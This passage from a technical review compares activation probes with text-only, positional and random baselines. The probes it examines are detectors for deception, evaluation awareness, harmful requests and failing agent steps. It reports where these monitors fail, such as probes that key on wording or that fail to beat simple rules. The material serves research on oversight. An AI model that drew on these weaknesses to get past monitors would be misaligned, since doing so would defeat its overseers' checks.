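Three further controls replace part of the system. The first replaces the probe's trained weights with a random direction. The second replaces the model with an untrained network that has the same architecture and random weights, so its activations still depend on the text but contain nothing the model has learned. The third replaces the activations the probe reads with the input embeddings, which are the token vectors before the model has combined them. Their average over a text is close to a count of each word. The last two controls can therefore reveal that a probe needs only the words. Shuffled labels and random directions cannot, because a probe trained to detect deception that has instead learned to recognise insider-trading scenes will easily beat both.

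### Head-to-head and added value

Once researchers have chosen a reference, they can compare it with the probe in two ways. In a head-to-head comparison, they score each separately and subtract. In an added-value comparison, they fit one classifier to the reference's features alone and another to those features plus the activations, and measure the improvement. With *B* for the reference's features, *A* for the activations and *S* for the score of a classifier fitted to them:

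$$\text{head-to-head gain} = S(A) - S(B), \qquad \text{added value} = S(B, A) - S(B)$$

A probe can do worse than a text reference head-to-head and still detect cases that the reference misses. Suppose the text reference catches 60 of 100 deceptive transcripts and the probe catches 40, neither with any false alarms, and the text reference missed 30 of the probe's 40. The probe catches 20 fewer transcripts, but using both detectors catches 30 more than using the text reference alone. Someone choosing a single detector should therefore take the text reference, but the 30 additional transcripts are good evidence that the activations contain information the text reference doesn't capture.

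Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed the added-value design for this reason. The word itself usually determines its part of speech, so a layer that encoded only the ambiguous cases would lose head-to-head to the input embeddings, despite containing exactly what the embeddings lack. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit a probe to the reference's features, with zeros in the places where the activations would go.
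2. Fit the same kind of probe to the reference's features and the activations together, and subtract the first score from the second.

If the score is log loss with its sign reversed, the added value estimates how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label once the reference is known, to the extent that this type of probe can use them. In principle, the added value is never smaller than the head-to-head gain, because the combined probe can always use the activations alone. Fitting error can make it slightly smaller, as it did for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, where the added value was 0.17 bits and the head-to-head gain was 0.18 bits.

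The choice of comparison changed a conclusion about ELMo. In a head-to-head comparison on parts of speech, the first layer beat the input embeddings by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16, which suggests that the information fades between layers. Measuring what each layer added to the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the gap between the layers was half as large. In RoBERTa, a later model with 12 layers, information that the embeddings lacked lasted into much deeper layers than head-to-head scores had suggested. The two designs showed the same trends for named entities and sentiment.

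Added value always depends on the type of probe. As with Garg's ceiling, a single model's activations cannot contain more information about a label than its input does. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. If a probe adds predictive value to a word-based classifier, the model has made some information easier to extract, though a stronger classifier might still extract it from the words.

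Researchers can also remove the reference's contribution by partial correlation. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, ranked tokens by a probe's score, by the model's confidence, and by how badly the model predicted the next token. Carmichael then subtracted the part of the first and third rankings that confidence could predict, and correlated the remainders. On GPT-2, controlling for confidence lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Adding a second measure of uncertainty, the spread of the model's output probabilities, lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. The remaining correlation reflects information beyond those particular controls, and another control may remove more, as the second one did on GPT-2.

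Matching avoids the need to model the reference. Kirin paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, so difficulty was identical within each pair. In a second experiment, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for confidence and puzzle features. Difficulty cannot explain that result, but the wording of the answers can, because a word-based classifier scored 75%.

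### Swamped features and oversized references

An added-value test works only if the combined classifier uses the reference's features. Kirin's probes used three layers on each of four loops, with 2,048 numbers per layer, or 24,576 in all. Earlier versions of the study combined these with a handful of surface features, such as token confidence, and compressed everything at once with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The surface features received 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe scored like a probe on the activations alone. No one noticed that the added-value test had become a head-to-head comparison.

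Kirin now compresses only the activations and adds the surface features afterwards. In the second experiment, which used 1,164 new puzzles, the reference scored 0.681, the activations 0.683 and the two together 0.734, so the added value over the reference was 0.053. If the activations had dominated the combined score again, it would have been about 0.683 and the added value only 0.002.

Adding features to a reference can also weaken it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) presents a protocol for checking whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The protocol trains a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen, and a reference to do the same from surface features. In simulations with no memorisation, Braun gave the reference more and more features while keeping the true difference between the two groups the same. With more features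 to fit, the reference's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, and the share of runs in which the probe's best gain over it looked significant rose from 3% to 99%. Researchers should therefore tune a large text reference as carefully as the probe.

### Intervals, margins and equivalence

The detector and the reference should be tested on the same cases, and related cases should stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Kirin traced inflated results in an earlier paper to rows that were built from the same source item but divided between the two sets. Kirin now splits by question, so all the answers to a question are in the same set. Mehrafarin and Konstas do the same, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

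A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the detector's gain over the reference. Researchers draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random with replacement, then score both methods on that draw and take the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Using the same draw for both methods removes variation they share, since a draw full of hard questions lowers both scores. Four answers to one question are not independent observations, so Kirin resamples questions, and Sadhu and colleagues resample matched pairs of texts. Testing many domains calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, one domain had passed only because computer rounding turned a threshold value of exactly 0.05 into 0.0499.

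The ordinary bootstrap doesn't refit the probe, so it misses the variation that retraining would introduce. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, a bootstrap over items produced false positives in up to 8.7% of runs, against a target of 5%. A test that refitted the probe to shuffled labels each time had a false positive rate between 2.0% and 2.5%. Kirin's result of 0.053 is a real example of this sensitivity to retraining. Its interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, but the assignment of questions to training folds depended on how the computer broke ties, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie orders. Kirin rightly calls it unresolved whether the activations add anything.

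To argue that the probe and the reference are equally good, researchers need to state in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, called the margin, and then rule out anything larger. A confidence interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small enough test set makes any difference non-significant. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

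Kirin's probe trailed DeBERTa by 0.012, with a 95% interval for the difference (probe minus DeBERTa) from −0.081 to 0.054. This would not establish equivalence within a margin of 0.05, because the 90% interval would probably still extend below −0.05. The result is compatible with both a tie and a DeBERTa lead large enough to matter.

For accuracy, the number of cases needed depends on how often exactly one of the two methods is right. Call that share *d* and the margin *m*. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the two really are equal:

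$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

If a probe and a text reference differ in this way on 10% of transcripts, a margin of two percentage points requires 1,546 transcripts, and a margin of five points requires 248. Any true difference between the probe and the reference raises the requirement.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model is as good as the original, and found that none had stated a margin in advance. In one experiment, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. On 17.66% of the problems, one method was right and the other wrong, but most of these disagreements cancelled out. Confirming equivalence within two points would have taken 2,730 problems. Similarly, a probe that ties with a text reference may still add value if it makes different mistakes.

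Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because any result will fit within a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, for each null result, the smallest margin the data would have satisfied, and treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. For one comparison with 33 cases, that limit was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper advises reading such a result as inconclusive.

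### Budget-matched nulls

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, so even a useless probe gets dozens of chances to score well. A random direction has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any fixed layer, because reversing a direction that scores 0.6 gives one that scores 0.4. Its expected score is higher than 0.5 when researchers select the best layer.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model is facing a test or a real user. In all six models, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at its best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The comparison is uneven because only the probe is scored at its best layer. With 100 test prompts per class, sampling noise alone would raise the best AUROC among 40 independent layers to about 0.59. That is well below 0.7, but random directions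 can also pick up real differences between the classes, which could raise their best score further.

In a budget-matched null, random directions go through the same search as the probe. Sadhu and colleagues put 200 random directions through the same procedure they used for their compliance probe. Across seven public benchmarks, the null ranged from 0.530 to 0.714. A probe that scored 0.70 would have been well above chance on every benchmark but below the null on two. Random directions probably score above chance because almost any direction overlaps a little with whatever separates the two classes, and the search tends to select layers where the overlap is large and has the right sign.

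Heidari and colleagues did match the search in another analysis. They correlated the probe's score with a judge's rating of how clearly the model's answer mentioned being tested, and compared the probe's highest correlation over all layers with the highest for random directions. The probe's peak was lower in four of the six models. A probe that beats such a null may still have learned only vocabulary. On one of Sadhu and colleagues' benchmarks, the probe scored 0.700 against a null of 0.549, while a word-based classifier scored 0.879.

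### When a flat reference is wrong

A constant or other flat reference assumes that the score would stay level if the state were absent. Braun tested this assumption for scores that vary with depth in the network. Memorised questions should become easier to tell apart from new ones as the model processes them, whereas differences in wording are already present at the input. Braun therefore looked for a rise in the probe's accuracy from layer to layer:

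$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,(a_\ell - b_\ell)$$

Here *a* is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, *b* is the reference's accuracy there, and the weights *w* grow with depth and add up to zero. If the reference is the same at every layer, it cancels out, so the oversized reference's single score no longer affects the result.

But differences in wording may not be equally easy to read at every layer. Braun simulated models that had memorised nothing but in which these differences became easier to read in deeper layers. The test wrongly reported contamination in 28% of runs when readability grew by 25%, and in 72% when it grew by 50%. In a second type of simulation, noise built up through the layers, and the accuracy of reading these differences fell from 0.754 to 0.657. The test then lost all its power, because the decline cancelled any rise due to memorisation.

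Braun solves this by measuring the reference profile. The protocol takes questions that the model cannot have seen and splits them into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspect questions differ from the unseen ones. A probe at each layer then learns to tell the two groups apart. Memorisation cannot produce the resulting profile, so the profile can replace *b*. In the simulation where the false-positive rate had reached 72%, this correction reduced it to 5%. The reference groups must also be as large as the groups in the main comparison, because accuracy depends on sample size. In one simulation, the false-positive rate was 21.7% when the reference groups were half that size and 6.7% when the sizes matched.

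On real Pythia models, the reference profiles varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers when the two groups came from different dates. But unlike a constant, the measured reference depended on how Braun split the unseen questions. In four audits of models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. When Braun included this uncertainty, the *p*-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the protocol then detected no contamination even in the models known to have it.

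## Do detectors that pick out a moment beat a fixed rule?

Some detectors have to identify when something happened, such as which step ruined an agent's run, where a chain of reasoning went wrong, or when a model settled on its answer. The simplest reference for them is a fixed position, such as the last step or the point three quarters of the way through. Detectors of failing steps have mostly lost to such a rule or tied with it, while detectors of settled answers and of newly arrived evidence have beaten it.

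### Why "the last step" is so hard to beat

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of agent runs, to study failures that raise no error. The agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer, and a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The last-step rule got its 67% to 96% on three groups of failed runs by Llama 3.1 models:

| Agent and task | Failed runs | Random step | Last step | Step with the most unusual activations |
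|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, airline | 39 | 14% | 67% | 31% |
| 8B, airline | 34 | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| 8B, retail | 110 | 31% | 96% | 12% |

The final column shows results for a detector that picks the step whose activations lie farthest from those of successful runs. It is correct on 13 retail runs (12%), but these are the 13 runs with only one step, which any method gets right. It did not find the labelled step in any longer run.

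The rule does well because of how Naagarajan and Streif assign the labels. They apply the correct actions to a fresh database to get a target state. Then they label the agent's earliest change to the database after which those actions can no longer produce the target. If there is no such change, they label the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run. In one airline run, the agent looked up a customer's details and transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. The correct change was still possible at every point, so the label went on the transfer.

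Most failures in the collection are of this kind. In a larger set of runs by the 8B model, Naagarajan and Streif checked every step of 596 failures and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail.

When replay can confirm the labeled step, the position rules lose their advantage. The best of them was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, which scores that high because many of these runs are short. The test used only 38 failures, and the interval for the best rule's accuracy, 28.9% to 60.5%, leaves room for a sizeable advantage. Still, the confirmed steps lie on average 42% of the way through the run, so a rule that names the last step is unlikely to work well.

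The labelling convention also lowers the scores of methods that read the run. In the 70B airline runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases and the labelled step in only 6, apparently because it looked for an early root cause. Naagarajan and Streif then told another language model, Mistral Small 24B, that abandoned tasks are labelled at the point of giving up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. It still did worse than the last-step rule, but much of the original shortfall came from interpreting "decisive" differently from the labels.

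### Positional lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best position rule, which they call positional lift. The calculation needs only the method's answers and the labelled steps that a benchmark already publishes:

1. Score the first-step, middle-step and last-step rules on every run. Calculate the accuracy of a random guess as well, which is the average of 1/*n* over runs of *n* steps.
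2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits and average the results.
3. Subtract that score from the method's accuracy, and report a bootstrap interval over runs and a permutation test against the same rule:

$$L = \text{Acc}_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{pos}}$$

4. When comparing several methods or benchmarks, correct for the number of tests. Credit only the methods whose lift remains positive after the correction.

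The second step keeps a lucky choice of rule from inflating the baseline that the method must beat. This made little difference in practice, since the average inflation across 13 groups of runs was 0.8 percentage points. Dividing the lift by the largest gain still possible over the rule, as a skill score does, makes a bigger difference. On the retail runs, where the last-step rule leaves less than four points to gain, the result is −23.3.

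Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to 30 method-benchmark pairs, and six showed a significant gain. In all six, a language model looked for the first wrong step in a written mathematics solution from the ProcessBench benchmark, where position only weakly predicts the label. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 52.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best position rule. None of the methods they ran on agent traces showed a significant gain.

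Other researchers' systems have done better on agents. Who&When is a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, with labels that its makers assigned independently of position. On its automatically generated runs, RAFFLES, a system in which language models reason about possible faults, reached 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. Six of ten published results on the benchmark beat the position rules by more than chance would explain. The best result in the paper that introduced Who&When did not, at 8.6% on the hand-crafted runs compared with 12.1% for always naming the last step.

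The lift also depends on which rules researchers try. On the generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time on held-out data, nearly twice the 14.2% for the best of the three standard rules. Against this rule, GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 14 points to 4, and the original paper's best result on these runs, 25.4%, is lower than the rule's. RAFFLES remains far ahead. Trying every fixed position takes almost no effort, so researchers have little reason to stop at the three standard rules.

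### A one-parameter rule for failed reasoning

In long mathematical reasoning, the failing step usually comes late but is rarely the last, so a good position rule needs one adjustable number. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule against probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

They split each piece of reasoning, called a trace, into steps of at least 400 tokens. From about every second step they had the model continue afresh, usually 8 or 16 times, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. This share estimates *V*ₜ, the chance of success from step *t*. The failing step is then

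$$t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{t : V_t^* \le 0.1\}, \qquad V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The failing step is the first step from which the chance of success stays at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. If a trace sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then builds on the error, the failing step is the one with the sign error. Some wrong traces have no failing step. In a "capability gap" the chance is 10% or less from the start, and in a "near miss" it is still above 10% at the end.

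For a trace of *L* steps, the length rule picks step *f*(*L* − 1), rounded to a whole number. Subhnil and colleagues chose the fraction *f* on problems outside the test set. The median failing step was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. An answer within two steps of the label counted as correct.

Their main probe is a small neural network that reads activations from every step of a finished trace. They trained it on 8,971 of the 4B model's traces with known failing steps and tested it on 2,289 traces from other problems. It was right 46.3% of the time, and the length rule was right 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. These runs used the same training and test problems, with five random seeds and two settings for a side task, so they are closer to one repeated result than to ten independent ones. For one of the settings,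 the interval for the average difference (probe minus rule) ran from −2.6 to +1.4 points. The result is therefore a tie, and the interval rules out a large gain from a single probe of this design.

On the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only one probe for this task. It predicts the chance of success at each step and derives the failing step from those predictions. The probe was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the length rule, and it did worse than the rule with every seed.

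The one exception was an ensemble that averaged the five 4B probes with the same side-task setting, which beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other setting, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. This is weak evidence, since only one of the two intervals excluded zero, and only barely. But on about a third of the test traces, either the probe or the rule was right but not both, and each was right about equally often. The probes therefore seem to pick up something besides length, though too little to beat the rule on their own.

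Controlling for position also removes most of the apparent signal in another probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On the 8B model, its predicted chance of success was 3.5 points lower at the failing step than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps at a similar depth in the trace. On the 4B model, the same control reduced the gap from 2.1 points to 0.2, with an interval that includes zero.

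### Can a detector know the failing step in advance?

A detector that runs while the model is still writing faces a further obstacle. The best reachable value *V*ₜ* depends on steps that the model has not yet sampled. Write *s*ₜ for everything up to step *t*. Subhnil and colleagues prove that some function of *s*ₜ always equals *V*ₜ* if and only if

$$\operatorname{Var}(V_t^* \mid s_t) = 0$$

If traces with the same beginning can have different best values, no detector that reads only that beginning, or the activations computed from it, can always report the right one. A detector could still estimate the average best value.

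This argument does not explain why the main probe did not beat the fixed rule, because that probe reads the finished trace, and the sequence of success chances along that trace determines the failing step. Subhnil and colleagues point this out, and they did not measure the variance.

They suspect noisy labels instead. With only 4 to 16 continuations per step, an unlucky sample can move the label. Labels from 8 continuations agreed with a more thorough estimate 63.8% of the time, and labels from 16 agreed 75.4% of the time. This noise lowers the best score any method can reach, but a rule that uses only the typical depth is affected less. The activations for each step were also taken from a position up to about 512 tokens too early, so in about half the traces, the activations for the final step actually came from an earlier one. The scoring allows an error of two steps, so the shift may not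 matter much, but Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the test with corrected positions.

### Detecting that a run failed

Both studies also tested the easier task of detecting whether a run failed at all. Activations did better on this task, although the margin depends on the reference.

Naagarajan and Streif's detector needs no examples of failure. For each step *t*, it takes the activations *h*ₜ just before the agent acts and measures their distance from the average over successful runs:

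$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the steps of successful runs, and *d* is the number of activations. A run's score is its largest *z*ₜ. On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
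| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The text-embedding reference measures how far a run's wording is from that of successful runs. Activations score higher than both this reference and transcript length, and the differences are statistically significant. The strongest reference is the number of steps, but the planned significance tests did not include it. Activations lead it by 0.071 overall but by only 0.014 on airline tasks. The lead is large on retail tasks, where only 18 runs succeeded. Statistically removing the effect of transcript length lowers the activation score to 0.679, so length accounts for part of that score. On runs with no tool error, where failures are hardest to notice, the detector scored 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720.

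The text embedding's weakness is partly due to which model played the customer. In an earlier set of runs, GPT-4o played the customer, and the text embedding scored 0.805, slightly above the 0.781 for activations. When a smaller open model played the customer, the text embedding fell to 0.547 while activations rose to 0.810. Whether the activations appeared to add anything therefore depended on the choice of customer model, which has nothing to do with the agent's internals.

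On the reasoning traces, the confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The text reference, which used eleven features of the writing, such as how often the model backtracks, scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The difference was reliably above zero, but Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to credit a probe with using information from the activations only if it beat the text reference by at least 0.05, and it fell short on both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, a small but real improvement.

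The confidence probe is less helpful for telling one kind of failure from another. On the 8B model, it rated 81% of the traces with a failing step as probably correct, compared with 47% of near misses. A second probe on the same activations, trained on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the first result may not mean that the model is more confident in traces with a failing step. The chance that a random trace with a failing step outscored a random near miss was 0.76 for the confidence probe and 0.40 for the second probe.

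The second probe's order may come from its training target, because a near miss by definition still has some chance of success at its last tested step. The target may not be the only cause, since the two probes also differ in whether they can read later steps, how training weights each step and how long training lasts. Either way, someone who saw only one of these probes could easily mistake an effect of the probe's training for a fact about the model.

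### Stopping when the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues looked for a different kind of moment, the point at which a model's answer stops changing. To find it, they cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer at once and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the boundary is usually sharp. The probe sorts sentences into three classes: no confident answer yet, a confident answer that the model will later drop, and the final answer. Reasoning stops once the probe classifies a set number of consecutive sentences as the final answer.

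gpt-oss-20b solved 80% of MATH-500 problems with its full reasoning. Cutting every trace at a fixed fraction lowered accuracy to as little as 57%. Stopping at the probe's first signal kept 89% of the original accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and used 26% fewer. Without retraining, the same probe also beat the fixed cuts on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, where it used 6% to 35% fewer tokens and lost at most 11 points of accuracy.

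The fixed cut had one unfair advantage. Cutting at 70% of a trace requires knowing its full length, which is unknown until the model finishes writing. The probe used only the sentences written so far and still performed better.

The reference was also weak because the earliest cut that Scalena and colleagues tried was at 50% of the tokens, while Google's Gemma 4 model reached its boundary after only 13% to 23%, depending on the benchmark. A fraction fitted to each model, like the one in the length rule, would have been a harder test. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing because that model's average boundary lies between 43% and 68%, close to several of the cuts.

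The comparison shows that the probe adapts to the individual trace, but not that it needs activations to do so. A model often writes out its answer around the time it settles on it, so a rule that stops when the same answer has appeared twice might do as well. Scalena and colleagues did not compare the probe with any text-based rule.

### Elapsed time as the reference

For a model that watches video, the natural position rule uses elapsed time. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether a model has already seen the part of a video that answers a question. Their labels come from timestamps that mark where this evidence appears. The evidence is more likely to have appeared as more of the video plays, so elapsed time alone can predict the label.

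How well elapsed time predicts readiness depends on the choice of negative examples. Its AUROC was 0.950 when all the "not ready" clips came from before the evidence, but 0.527 when they came from both before and after it. On this balanced sample, probes on seven video models scored between 0.733 and 0.905, so elapsed time cannot explain their success.

Balancing is impossible if the model sees everything from the start of the video up to the present, because the evidence arrives once and stays in view. In that case the probe has to beat the clock directly:

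| Test set | Elapsed time | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| ST-Evidence, multiple choice | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| ST-Evidence-Gen | 0.722 | 0.827 |
| HERBench, order of shots | 0.956 | 0.980 |

The probe scores highest, at 0.980, on the set where it gains least over the clock, 0.024. That gain is more than half of the possible improvement, but because there was so little room to improve, Ben-Ami and colleagues do not use this set to show that the signal exists. They use it only to check that the probe still works when the model answers wrongly.

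Their strictest design makes any clock useless. It takes two questions about one video and two clips, each of which contains the evidence for only one of the questions:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | ready | not ready |
| Question 2 | not ready | ready |

Each clip appears once as a positive case and once as a negative one. A score that depends only on the clip, such as its time, brightness or amount of motion, therefore has the same distribution in both classes and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. So does a score that depends only on the question. Across 1,208 such sets, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.727, which requires information about how the question and the clip fit together.

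The signal is also useful for choosing when to answer. On videos of accidents from the Oops! dataset, a model that always answered from the last clip was right 48.7% of the time. Choosing the clip where the model was most confident gave 60.6%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 67.6%. Answering from the last clip does badly here because the accident is often no longer visible by then.

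### What separates the wins from the losses

One difference is how much the position of the moment varies. On the retail tasks, the last-step rule is nearly unbeatable because almost every label is at the end. But an answer can settle at very different points in a trace, even for the same model. Traces from gpt-oss-20b were on average more than twice as long when they included at least one wrong answer before the final one as when they went straight to it, so a rule that always picks the same fraction of the trace cannot suit both.

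A detector can still fail to beat a fixed rule when the position of the moment varies, because the variation makes the rule less accurate without making the detector more accurate. TRAIL is a set of 143 long agent traces in which human annotators marked the errors. Fixed positions are right at most 10% of the time, but GPT-4o, given a summary of every step, never named the exact labelled step. Four fifths of the traces contain more than one marked error, so which step counts as correct is partly a matter of choice.

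The kind of event may matter more. Whether a model has settled on an answer or seen the evidence it needs is a fact about its situation at that moment, so its activations could plausibly reflect it. But in SILENT-Bench the failing step depends on a database and a labelling convention, and in the Qwen3 traces it depends on how often other continuations would have succeeded, so a model could make the fatal mistake without any change in its activations that marks it as fatal.

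The tests also differed in difficulty. Subhnil and colleagues fitted their length rule to data and scored predictions on whether they fell within two steps of a particular step. Scalena and colleagues used the same few fractions for every model and measured accuracy against tokens saved, so stopping slightly late barely hurt the probe's results. The probe would look much weaker if scored on exact location, since on MATH-500 with gpt-oss-20b it fired at the exact boundary sentence in only 27% of traces.

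These studies differ in their models, probes and scoring, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes. A direct test would be feasible, because two of the studies use Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. Researchers could train one type of probe to find both the settled answer and the failing step in the same traces, and compare it each time with a fraction fitted to that model.

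## Do probes for harm, deception and test awareness beat a reader of the text alone?

Probes usually don't beat a text-only reader by much on test data that resembles their training data. On such data, a classifier fitted to word counts does nearly as well as probes for harmful requests and broken rules, because the wording largely reveals the labels. Probes can have a larger advantage when both methods are tested on an unfamiliar kind of data. Results are mixed when the text reader is a language model given the same transcript, and depend on how many false alarms a monitor may raise and whether the reader can see the monitored model's reasoning.

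### Why the reference has to use the words

A position rule can be hard to beat when a detector has to pick out a moment. When the detector instead judges a whole text, for example for harm, the corresponding fixed reference is a constant score. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is very easy to exceed, since checking for any word that is more common in one class than the other is enough.

Such cues get into datasets easily. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o to write the training examples directly, a few telltale words revealed which examples were high-stakes. They then had GPT-4o invent a range of situations and write requests to fit each one. They also used a word-count classifier to identify and remove examples whose label was obvious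 from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Many text references count words or short strings of characters, often with TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. An observer that reads the text is usually harder for a probe to beat than these counts.

### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activations in the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Each dataset combined one collection of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, with one collection of harmless requests, such as Alpaca. On held-out requests from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. The text reference was naive Bayes, which adds up how strongly each word or short phrase points to one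 class. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new requests were harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%, so most of the false alarms came from the original phrasing. Alarming words also caused false alarms, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

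The probes also did badly on collections they had not trained on. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless requests in one new collection, Dolly, but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another, HarmBench. Always answering "harmless" would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench, so the 0.5% does not show that the probe was worse than chance. With the thresholds they had learned, the probes were hardly better than a constant answer, which has a balanced accuracy (the average of the two accuracies) of 50%. Theirs ranged from 45% to 57.5% across the 14 combinations of model and training set.

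The comparison with naive Bayes used familiar collections, but Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared probes with word counts on unfamiliar data. Schwarz trained probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained two TF-IDF classifiers, using the same 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests. Schwarz tested them first on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, then on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, a pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation.

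| AUROC | Broad test | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, after training on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word TF-IDF | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Character TF-IDF | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |

On the broad test, the probes led the text references by at most 0.023. Every method did worse on the matched pairs. The word-count method fell almost to chance, while the probes kept 40% to 72% of their lead over a constant prediction. So what the probes learned from AdvBench and Alpaca carried over to new wording much better than vocabulary did.

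This advantage in ranking did little to help the probes classify requests at their original thresholds. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the training collections. On the matched pairs, the Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Across the five models, balanced accuracy at these thresholds was 50% to 63%. Choosing new thresholds on other matched pairs raised it to 67% to 77%, compared with 50% to 56% for the word counts.

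The TF-IDF classifiers reached 0.95 once they were trained on matched pairs (the table's last column), so the harmful and legitimate requests still differed in wording after their topics were matched. The probes in that column were newly trained on three of the models and scored slightly higher. But when Schwarz tested whether activations improved on a text classifier's predictions, the estimated improvements were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero.

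Word counts are much worse at predicting a detector's mistakes than at predicting whether text is harmful. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes probes on the internal state of safety classifiers, trained to predict whether a classifier's verdict agrees with its operator's policy. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, while a text reference using the same kind of features as Wang and colleagues' naive Bayes caught 7% to 56%. The probe led by at least 21.6 points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. A likely reason is that the classifier already uses the obvious words, so the items it misses are those with misleading wording.

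### Large readers and cheap probes

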